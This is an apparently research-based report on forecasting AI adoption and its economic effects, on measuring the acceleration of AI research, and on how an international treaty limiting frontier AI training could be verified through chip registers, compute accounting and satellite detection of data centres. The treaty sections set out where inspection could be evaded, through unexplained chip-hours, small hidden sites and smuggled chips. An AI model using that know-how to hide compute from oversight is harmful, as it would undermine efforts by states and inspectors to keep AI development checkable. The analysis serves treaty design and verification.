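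The curve with a rising ceiling in the table shows how hard this is to detect. For five years, it stays within 0.7 percentage points of the curve with a fixed ceiling of 80 percent. After ten years, the fixed ceiling is beginning to slow growth, while the curve with the rising ceiling is still climbing by more than five points a year.

Improvements in AI can also change what the figures measure. If an office worker stops visiting a chatbot because the word processor now does the same job, Microsoft's measured share falls even though use hasn't fallen. A new survey question can raise a measured share even though use hasn't risen, as happened with American firms in November 2025.

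### AI compared with the computer and the internet

Microsoft calls AI's adoption the fastest in history and says 1.2 billion people used it in its first three years. Bengio and colleagues write that AI has spread faster than the personal computer and has at least 700 million weekly users. The two figures don't conflict, because the first includes everyone who has tried AI and the second only regular users. Neither figure compares AI with earlier technologies at the same number of years after their introduction.

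*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) compares the early spread of personal computers, the internet and generative AI among Americans aged 18 to 64. Three years after IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, 19.7 percent used a computer. Three years after the internet opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995, 30.1 percent used it. In August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, 54.6 percent used generative AI.

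How fast each technology appears to have spread depends on the starting date. Counted from 1977, when Apple, Commodore and Tandy all sold home computers, the computer took seven years to reach 19.7 percent. Comin and Mestieri date the personal computer from 1973 and the internet from 1983, which means the computer took 11 years to reach its figure and the internet took 15. The equivalent date for generative AI might be 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. AI would then have taken eight years to reach 54.6 percent, which still puts it ahead. If AI were dated from the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name, it would be one of the slowest technologies of the century to spread.

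Counting from ChatGPT's release also makes AI's spread look faster. People remember that release as the beginning because so many signed up, and earlier chatbots and writing tools attracted far fewer users.

The choice of survey matters even more. Microsoft's figures for AI use in the United States were 26.3 percent in the first half of 2025 and 31.3 percent in early 2026. By that measure, AI at three years old was roughly as widely used as the internet was at the same age.

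Fast early adoption is weak evidence of how far AI use will eventually spread. An IBM personal computer cost more than $1,500 in 1981, whereas ChatGPT was free to anyone with a browser. AI could therefore spread quickly among people who already had a computer or phone, but free access didn't help people who had neither.

### How earlier forecasts of AI adoption did

Few forecasts of AI adoption are old enough to check against results, and the clearest case was a large underestimate. In its *State of the Digital Decade 2024* report, the European Commission projected from existing trends that 17 percent of EU businesses would use AI by 2030. Eurostat measured 20 percent in 2025. The projection relied on data up to 2023, when the share was 8 percent and ChatGPT had only just begun to affect it. The 2025 survey covered more technologies, which may have raised its figure a little, but the share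 had already reached 13.5 percent in 2024.

The research company Gartner predicted in October 2023 that more than 80 percent of enterprises would have used generative AI models or applications by 2026. Whether it was right depends on which businesses count as enterprises, since McKinsey's figure is 88 percent (for any kind of AI) but the Census Bureau's is 24.6 percent.

Firms' expectations over a few months were more accurate. The Census Bureau's business survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months. In early 2024, the answers implied a rate of about 6.6 percent by that autumn, and the actual rate was about 6 percent. Answers from the summer of 2025 can't be checked this way because the Bureau changed the question before the six months were up.

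Expert forecasts mostly concern later dates. In 2025, a panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median forecast that generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours in 2030. Bick and colleagues measured 5.2 percent in early 2026, so that share would have to grow about 30 percent a year to match the forecast.

A forecaster with only Microsoft's two figures for 2025 would have predicted 17.8 or 17.9 percent for the second quarter of 2026, whichever ceiling they chose. The actual figure was 18.8 percent. The share had risen by only 2.5 points, so an error of one point meant that the forecast missed 40 percent of the growth.

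### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Extrapolating the share of people who use AI is defensible for a year or two ahead, within a single series whose method doesn't change. With Microsoft's figures placed at their actual dates, the curves with ceilings of 30 and 80 percent give 21.7 and 22.6 percent for the second quarter of 2027, and continuing the latest quarterly increase gives 22.8 percent. Given the error in the test above, a range of 21 to 24 percent would be reasonable.

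Beyond about three years, a forecast depends mostly on the assumed ceiling, so a forecaster should state that ceiling and show the results for several others. The ceiling matters less in countries where use is already high. The share in the United Arab Emirates is 73.3 percent, so it can rise by at most 27 points, and it won't fall unless people there give up AI.

A wide range conveys the uncertainty of a longer-term forecast better than a single curve does. Wagenvoort and colleagues forecast that solar power will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours in 2050, a sixteenfold range, even though solar has decades of consistent records and is measured in a unit that doesn't change.

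## Forecasting economic effects and AI progress from AI use

Even a perfect forecast of AI use would not be enough to predict how much that use will add to a country's output or how capable AI will become. Economists have a standard calculation for the effect on output, in which adoption is one of four factors. AI use is also linked to AI progress, through money and computing power, but much more loosely.

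### From tasks to output

The economist Daron Acemoglu set out the usual calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × adoption × saving in labour cost × labour's share of costs

The share of tasks affected is the wage-weighted share of work that AI could speed up. Adoption is the fraction of that work on which people use AI. Estimates of the labour saving usually come from experiments that compare workers with and without AI. Multiplying by labour's share of costs converts the labour saving into a saving on total costs, because firms also pay for buildings and machines. The result is the extra output from the same labour and capital.

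Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect about 20 percent of tasks and estimated that using it would be profitable for 23 percent of those within ten years. In experiments on writing and customer support, the average saving was 27 percent. With a labour share of 57 percent, the gain is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or 0.7 percent over the decade.

The OECD paper *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025) describes three paths for American AI adoption over ten years. Adoption reaches 23 percent if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, 40 percent if it spreads like earlier digital technologies, and 60 percent if it spreads like mobile phones. The table combines the slowest and fastest paths with Acemoglu's other figures, and then with a case where AI can help with half of all tasks.

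| Tasks affected, % | Adoption, % | Gain over ten years, % | Gain per year, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 60 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 23 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 60 | 4.6 | 0.45 |

The share of tasks matters about as much as adoption, so exact adoption figures would still leave a wide range of estimates. Published forecasts of AI's effect on output per worker in the United States vary more than the estimates in the table. Chaar and colleagues cite 1.5 percentage points a year from Goldman Sachs, 1 point from the economists Aghion and Bunel, and almost nothing from Acemoglu. Computers and communications added 1 to 1.5 points a year in the boom of 1995 to 2005. Output per worker rises more than the gains in the table because more productive firms also buy more equipment. If investment adjusts fully, the 0.45 points in the last row become about 0.8.

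The adoption rate in the formula also differs from the usual headline figures. In early 2026, 43 percent of American workers used generative AI, but for only 5.2 percent of all working hours. The share of hours is the better input because it roughly replaces the product of the first two factors. It gives a gain of 0.052 × 0.27 × 0.57, or 0.8 percent. If the saving from the experiments holds in ordinary work, American workers had already passed Acemoglu's ten-year figure about two years after he published it. If AI assists with 18 percent of working hours in 2030, as the expert panel expected, the gain would be 2.8 percent, an increase of 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year from early 2026.

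The 27 percent saving is now probably the weakest number in the calculation. It comes from early chatbots and tasks that suited them, but today's agents can do some jobs almost entirely. Fan and Nguyen used much larger savings per task, which is one reason their estimate came to 3.4 percent of GDP.

### What productivity statistics show so far

Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth in recent years, and Bick and colleagues find a relationship of similar size in the United States and Europe. That similarity makes a fluke less likely, but they don't claim that AI caused the growth. Software companies, for example, use a lot of AI, but their productivity was already growing quickly before ChatGPT. A forecaster who attributed the whole relationship to AI would credit AI with some growth that would have happened anyway. Bick and colleagues found no clear link between AI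 use and employment.

Productivity statistics could also understate the effect of AI, because reorganising a business costs money before it earns any. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call the resulting pattern *The Productivity J-Curve*. Suppose 5 of a firm's 100 employees spend a year redesigning its work around AI, and output falls from 100 to 95. Measured productivity falls because official statistics don't count the new way of working as output. If the redesign later lifts output to 110, productivity appears to rise 16 percent, although the true gain over the starting point is 10 percent. After adjusting for this kind of hidden investment in computers and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put American productivity in 2017 at 15.9 percent above the official level.

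Factory owners waited decades for the full benefit of electric motors, which fits this pattern. But the argument is hard to test while the gains are missing, because a technology that will never produce any looks the same at that stage. Direct evidence of reorganisation, such as spending on retraining or changes in who does which job, would help distinguish delayed gains from absent ones.

### Different gains in different countries

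The OECD work that Chaar and colleagues summarise finds that Italy and Japan would gain about half as much labour productivity from AI as the United States, because they are expected to adopt AI more slowly and have less of the knowledge-intensive work that AI speeds up. For countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to support AI, the projected gain in labour productivity is as low as 0.05 to 0.3 percentage points a year over the next decade.

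Data on AI use make a bigger difference to forecasts for poor countries. Chaar and colleagues cite an IMF estimate that AI might contribute roughly half as much to productivity growth in low-income countries as in advanced economies. The estimate assumes that adoption follows an index of each country's preparedness for AI. But ChatGPT use per person in low-income countries is about a tenth of the rich-country level. If adoption stayed at a tenth and nothing else differed, AI would contribute a tenth as much to productivity growth as in advanced economies.

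A country that catches up in AI use may still not catch up in productivity. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an IMF working paper (Imam and Temple, 2026), finds that countries have narrowed gaps in capital and schooling more readily than gaps in productivity. It estimates that a country in the lowest productivity group would take about 65 years on average to leave it if its human capital (roughly, its people's education and skills) is below a certain threshold, compared with 25 years if it is above. These estimates describe the past, and AI could shorten those times by making new methods easier to learn. But if AI mainly helps skilled workers and capable firms, two countries with the same share of AI users could have quite different gains.

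### From use to revenue and computing power

AI use could also speed up AI progress. AI companies spend customers' payments on compute, and researchers use that compute to make better models, which attract more customers. Each step is plausible, but none is predictable enough for a forecaster to estimate the next model's capability from the number of users.

Revenue has grown far faster than the number of users. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Microsoft's estimate of the share of people using AI worldwide rose by about 15 percent between the second half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Some of Anthropic's new revenue may have come from competitors, but much of the difference surely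 reflects heavier use per user, since a company that deploys agents can multiply its spending on AI without adding users.

Current revenue also pays for only part of the compute. The same filing shows an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, which Anthropic blames mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It also shows about $895 billion in future spending commitments, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have made similar commitments. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports Bloomberg's total of more than $3 trillion for the five companies, which includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

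These companies can spend revenue from advertising, shopping and cloud computing as well as from AI customers, and all of them can borrow. The amount of compute they build therefore depends on how much investors expect people to use AI in several years. Disappointing use would eventually cut spending, but existing contracts would keep new data centres opening for a while. Figures on paid use are more useful for predicting such a cut than counts of people who have tried a free chatbot.

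### From compute to capability

More compute doesn't translate into better models at a fixed rate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has dominated recent growth in capability. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

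*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by outside researchers, also estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train this year would take 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. If a developer also doubled its training compute every year, the combined effect would be equivalent to a twelvefold annual increase in compute, with algorithmic improvements accounting for 72 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

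The split is less clean than this arithmetic suggests. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods help only in large training runs. In his invented example, a method improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer without the compute for the large run would miss most of the benefit. Researchers also need compute to test ideas, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His statement weakens the case for predicting capability from the size of training runs, but revenue could still fund experiments that lead to better methods.

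### How fast capability is growing

A widely used measure of capability comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log H − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50 percent.

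The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. In about the same period, Microsoft's estimate of the share of people using AI grew by a quarter, so nobody could have inferred either growth rate from the other.

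The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in those human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

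Horizons are much shorter when measured on real work inside AI companies. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, which is a horizon of very roughly three hours by METR's definition. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80 percent of the time, and finds that extrapolations from METR's chart give 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real tasks often lack the clear instructions and computer-checkable answers that test tasks have. Some internal tasks may also be impossible, which would lower the measured horizon, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

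### Progress that public use can miss

An AI company can use AI to speed up its own research without anyone else using AI more. A tenth of a percentage point in Microsoft's world figure is about 5 million people, far more than all the employees of the leading AI companies. Those employees can also use models their companies haven't released. If a company moves chips from serving customers to research, public use could slow down while progress accelerates.

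Some evidence suggests that AI research has already sped up. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

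Readers can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from all developers. In a November comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's may have done the same a year later. This explains the timing without any help from automated AI researchers, though it doesn't rule out such help.

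Public data had shown no such change. According to IFP, an American think tank, Epoch AI's independent tests had found no recent acceleration as of August 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that the acceleration is visible only if you count unreleased models.

### Measuring AI's use in AI research

AI researchers' use of AI would be a better early sign of fast progress than the public's use, but the easiest measures exaggerate the speedup. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, but METR estimates only about a twofold effect on capability. Coding is one part of research, and experiments still have to wait for chips. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as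 fast speeds up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the company's internal counts of code and experiments.

Spending on agents has a similar weakness. Some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent time a day, which shows how much they rely on agents but not what they get for the money. OpenAI's November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), separates inputs such as agent use from outputs such as its models' scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

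Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. To measure the division of compute, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log every computing job and publish the totals for research and for serving customers. In their illustration, capabilities research takes 66 percent of compute in an unrestrained company and 20 percent in one that has agreed to slow down.

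Kaplan discusses another candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss is precise, and marketing is unlikely to affect it, but it misses improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. For forecasting, the most useful single series would be the capability of each company's best internal model, with the dates it was finished and released. This would show both the pace of progress and how far public models lag behind. Data on agent use and compute allocation could then help explain changes in that pace.

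### Whether slow adoption limits AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's large economic effects will take decades. They distinguish between inventing methods, building products and getting people to adopt them. However good a model is, a hospital still has to test it, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators. They give little weight to large numbers of users. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. By early 2026 the share of working hours in the United States was above that range but still small.

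In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their economy, rather than by dominating the industry that invents it. The United States overtook Britain partly because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine-based production across industries. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, which spread computers more widely. If Ding is right, the share of work done with AI across many sectors is a better guide to a country's future power than the quality of its best model. Microsoft's user share would be a poor substitute for that measure because it includes personal use.

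People who expect AI to automate AI research reply that the gains could come before most firms have reorganised. Better AI would do more research and so produce still better AI, without customers having to change how they work. A system that could do a whole job might also require less reorganisation, since a firm could assign work to it much as it would to a new employee. A lead of a few months in AI development could then matter more than the decades of diffusion that Ding describes. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

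Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of compute makes extra research labour almost worthless. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, and he leaves open whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation. Even without continued acceleration, he expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

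Much depends on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to deciding what is worth researching. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised. The result favours his side for now, but it concerns the public models of late 2026, and their abilities are changing quickly. Figures on public use won't settle this soon, because the share of people using AI could keep rising at its present pace whether or not research inside the laboratories has started to advance much faster than research elsewhere.

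## What an AI treaty would need checked, and what chip counts can show

As of mid-2026, no treaty limited the development of frontier AI, so proposals are the only guide to what inspectors would need to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compared eight proposals, most of which rely on controlling AI chips. Public chip counts can already show which companies own most of the world's AI compute, but they can't rule out a state having a hidden data centre.

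### Four kinds of promise

A state could promise to limit model training, research, or particular uses of AI, or to share access and benefits with other states. Each promise would require different evidence to verify.

A limit on training usually caps the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Checking it requires knowing how many chips a state has and what they are used for. In the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort.

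Research needs far less hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work on fewer than eight H100s, the Nvidia AI chips that researchers use as a standard unit. No known method could find every group of chips that small, so inspectors would have to learn what people are working on. Scher lists 28 possible ways to do so, including rewards for whistleblowers, auditors stationed inside AI companies and automated review of code. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, which would make this easier. But AI systems may soon do much of the research, and they are easier to copy and harder to detect than people.

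Checking limits on how AI is used requires identifying the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test, before deploying a model widely, whether it would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. An inspector would need to confirm the test result and check that the model in use is the one that was tested. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about rules on AI in weapons, which are mobile and secret, and expect verification there to remain limited even after five years of work.

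Promises to share are easier to check in one respect, because a state can largely see for itself whether the chips or model access it was promised have arrived. It is harder for the giver to know whether the recipient will misuse them. Harack and colleagues consider such deals about as verifiable as earlier ones over civilian nuclear energy, provided the giver can tolerate this risk.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

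*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full treaty text. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers think superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

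The draft bans any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would first see the code and data and check that the developer was using only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

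These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Other proposals are far more permissive. Four of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set ceilings, which range from 10^24 to 10^27.

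To enforce the limits, the draft requires every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of these groups, with locations, types, quantities and serial numbers where available. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

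The figure of 16 is based on how long training would take. An H100 can perform almost 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, which Scher and colleagues consider impractically slow. But an undeclared group of the permitted size could reach 10^23 operations in 73 days, enough to break the limit on further training of existing models.

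The draft also bans research that would advance frontier AI, with exceptions for safe, specialised applications such as self-driving cars. States that join could keep buying chips under supervision, while sales to outsiders would normally be refused. Access to chips is therefore one of the main incentives to join.

### Declared and undeclared activity

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state has described its declared activities accurately and that it has no undeclared ones.

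To check declared activity, inspectors might rerun part of a training run in a data centre that both sides trust and see whether they get the same result. They would also test whether the finished model has the properties the treaty requires.

Undeclared activity could happen in a known data centre or a hidden one. For known data centres, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", which resembles how nuclear inspectors account for uranium. The operator records what its chips did, inspectors check the records, and the two sides work out whether the chips had enough time left over for a violation.

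Inspectors would have little margin for error. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of them, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. At half speed, that is enough for 1.3 × 10^24 operations, which is over the draft's limit. To rule out a training run over the limit, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of the month's chip-hours. If the operator could combine a whole year's unexplained hours in one run, they would have to account for 99.7 percent of the year's.

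Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

The last three are closest to being ready, though it is unclear how well they would work. The first three still have unsolved technical problems. Harack and colleagues think external devices might take as little as several months of focused effort, whereas new chip features would take years to design and spread through the world's stock of chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that, until then, physical inspections can often substitute for the missing technology.

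None of the devices can monitor a data centre that nobody has found. Harack and colleagues think satellites and intelligence work can be used to check whether a state's declarations are complete, but cannot reliably show what a rival's chips are computing.

### Why the proposals count chips

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons to base verification on compute. Frontier AI needs a lot of compute, large installations are physically detectable, states can deny compute to others, it is measurable, and few companies can supply it. Most of these reasons don't apply to data and algorithms because people can copy them at almost no cost.

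The supply chain for advanced AI chips is unusually narrow. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to follow chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres. Following chips would also help if developers learned to train one model across many small sites, since each site might look harmless by itself.

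If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would only have to search for chips made before tracking began. That existing stock is the main difficulty, and the best public figures on it come from Epoch AI.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures compute in H100-equivalents, mostly by dividing each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. A Google TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3. The world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, according to an Epoch AI analysis reposted as *Largest AI Data Center*.

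Koopmanschap and Barten, who call these units "chips", report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to specific companies. Epoch AI assigned another 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Ownership is very concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding a combined 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

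Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership figures starts from chip makers' revenue, not a count of individual chips. Nvidia has said that roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from its few largest customers. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against the customers' capital spending. This method works well enough to rank the big owners, but it can't replace a register of serial numbers.

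The figures also don't show where the chips are or who uses them. American companies often build data centres abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use.

The figures for China are weaker. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there, at least on paper. As Huawei's share grows, analysts will learn less about China's stock of chips from the accounts of American chip makers. The Chinese total also leaves out smuggled chips.

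### Estimating what was smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in breach of American export controls. That is about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first, which gets more weight, adds up chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Its median is 530,000. The second multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by the amount each one sells, which gives 700,000.

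The rough agreement between the methods is encouraging, but both depend on guesses about undetected diversion. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about 25 percent of diverted compute has been detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the true total would be 400,000 at the central rate, 1 million at the lowest and 125,000 at the highest. Two cases make up about 90 percent of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of alleged diversions, and most of the allegations are unproven.

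Adding the central estimate to China's recorded stock raises it from 1.12 million to about 1.78 million, an increase of nearly 60 percent. The world total would hardly change, because chip makers presumably recorded those chips as sales to someone else. If a treaty limited each state's chips, the national figure used to check it would therefore contain a large error even if the world total were right.

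### Finding the data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the data centres holding 15 percent of the world's AI compute. That figure was already out of date, and probably comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* reports that coverage reached 26 percent by the end of March 2026 and 44 percent, across 86 sites, by September.

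Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre work gives the latest estimate of coverage as 46 percent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. A research group using mostly public sources has roughly tripled its coverage, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But most of the sites it covers are in the United States, where companies announce their plans and many local governments publish building permits. An American inspector would most need to know about sites in other countries.

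Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse in satellite images. Epoch AI counts and measures the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers draw, then converts that estimate into compute using the likely type of chip.

Epoch AI expects a site's true power to be within a factor of 1.4 of its estimate about 80 percent of the time. Even if the type of chip were known, a site estimated at 100,000 H100-equivalents could therefore easily hold anywhere from 71,000 to 140,000. Errors can also be larger. Epoch AI at first mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building that size. Some Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

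The images are more useful for checking what companies and governments announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, Tennessee, and found that announcements didn't always match the activity visible on the ground. Satellite images can show that a declared building exists and when its roof went on, but not the chips inside.

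### Ageing thresholds and shrinking sites

A fixed threshold becomes less strict as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is slower than the sixfold estimate in the previous section. A model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 after 4.2 years at the threefold rate, or after 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. Sixteen undeclared H100s could then train it in a week, instead of the two years they would need now.

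Their main reply is that the treaty would also ban research that improves algorithms. The head of its technical body could immediately lower the thresholds for 30 days, but the United States and China would have to agree to keep the change after that. Approved training runs would also give early warning of any progress made despite the ban.

Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its current level. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting research to a tenth would stretch the 4.2 years to 42. But progress is uneven, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at threefold a year. Their reply also depends on the research ban, which chip counts can't check because much research needs so few chips.

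Lower thresholds also mean that inspectors must find smaller sites. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach 10^24 operations and what someone outside might notice. The times assume that the chips run at half speed and work together perfectly.

| Size, H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 operations | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very large building and power supply |
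| 10,000 | 28 hours | Cooling plant unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 4 months | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 2 years | Almost nothing |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that. They base this on a single study, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. They think other countries can't rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively hiding it. A site far too small for satellites to find could therefore break the draft's limit within weeks.

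Scher and colleagues accept that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be difficult to find. To find them, they would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and each country's police, with foreign inspectors watching. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could train across many small sites with little loss. They still think verification is workable, but the monitoring equipment would then have to go into small data centres as well as large ones.

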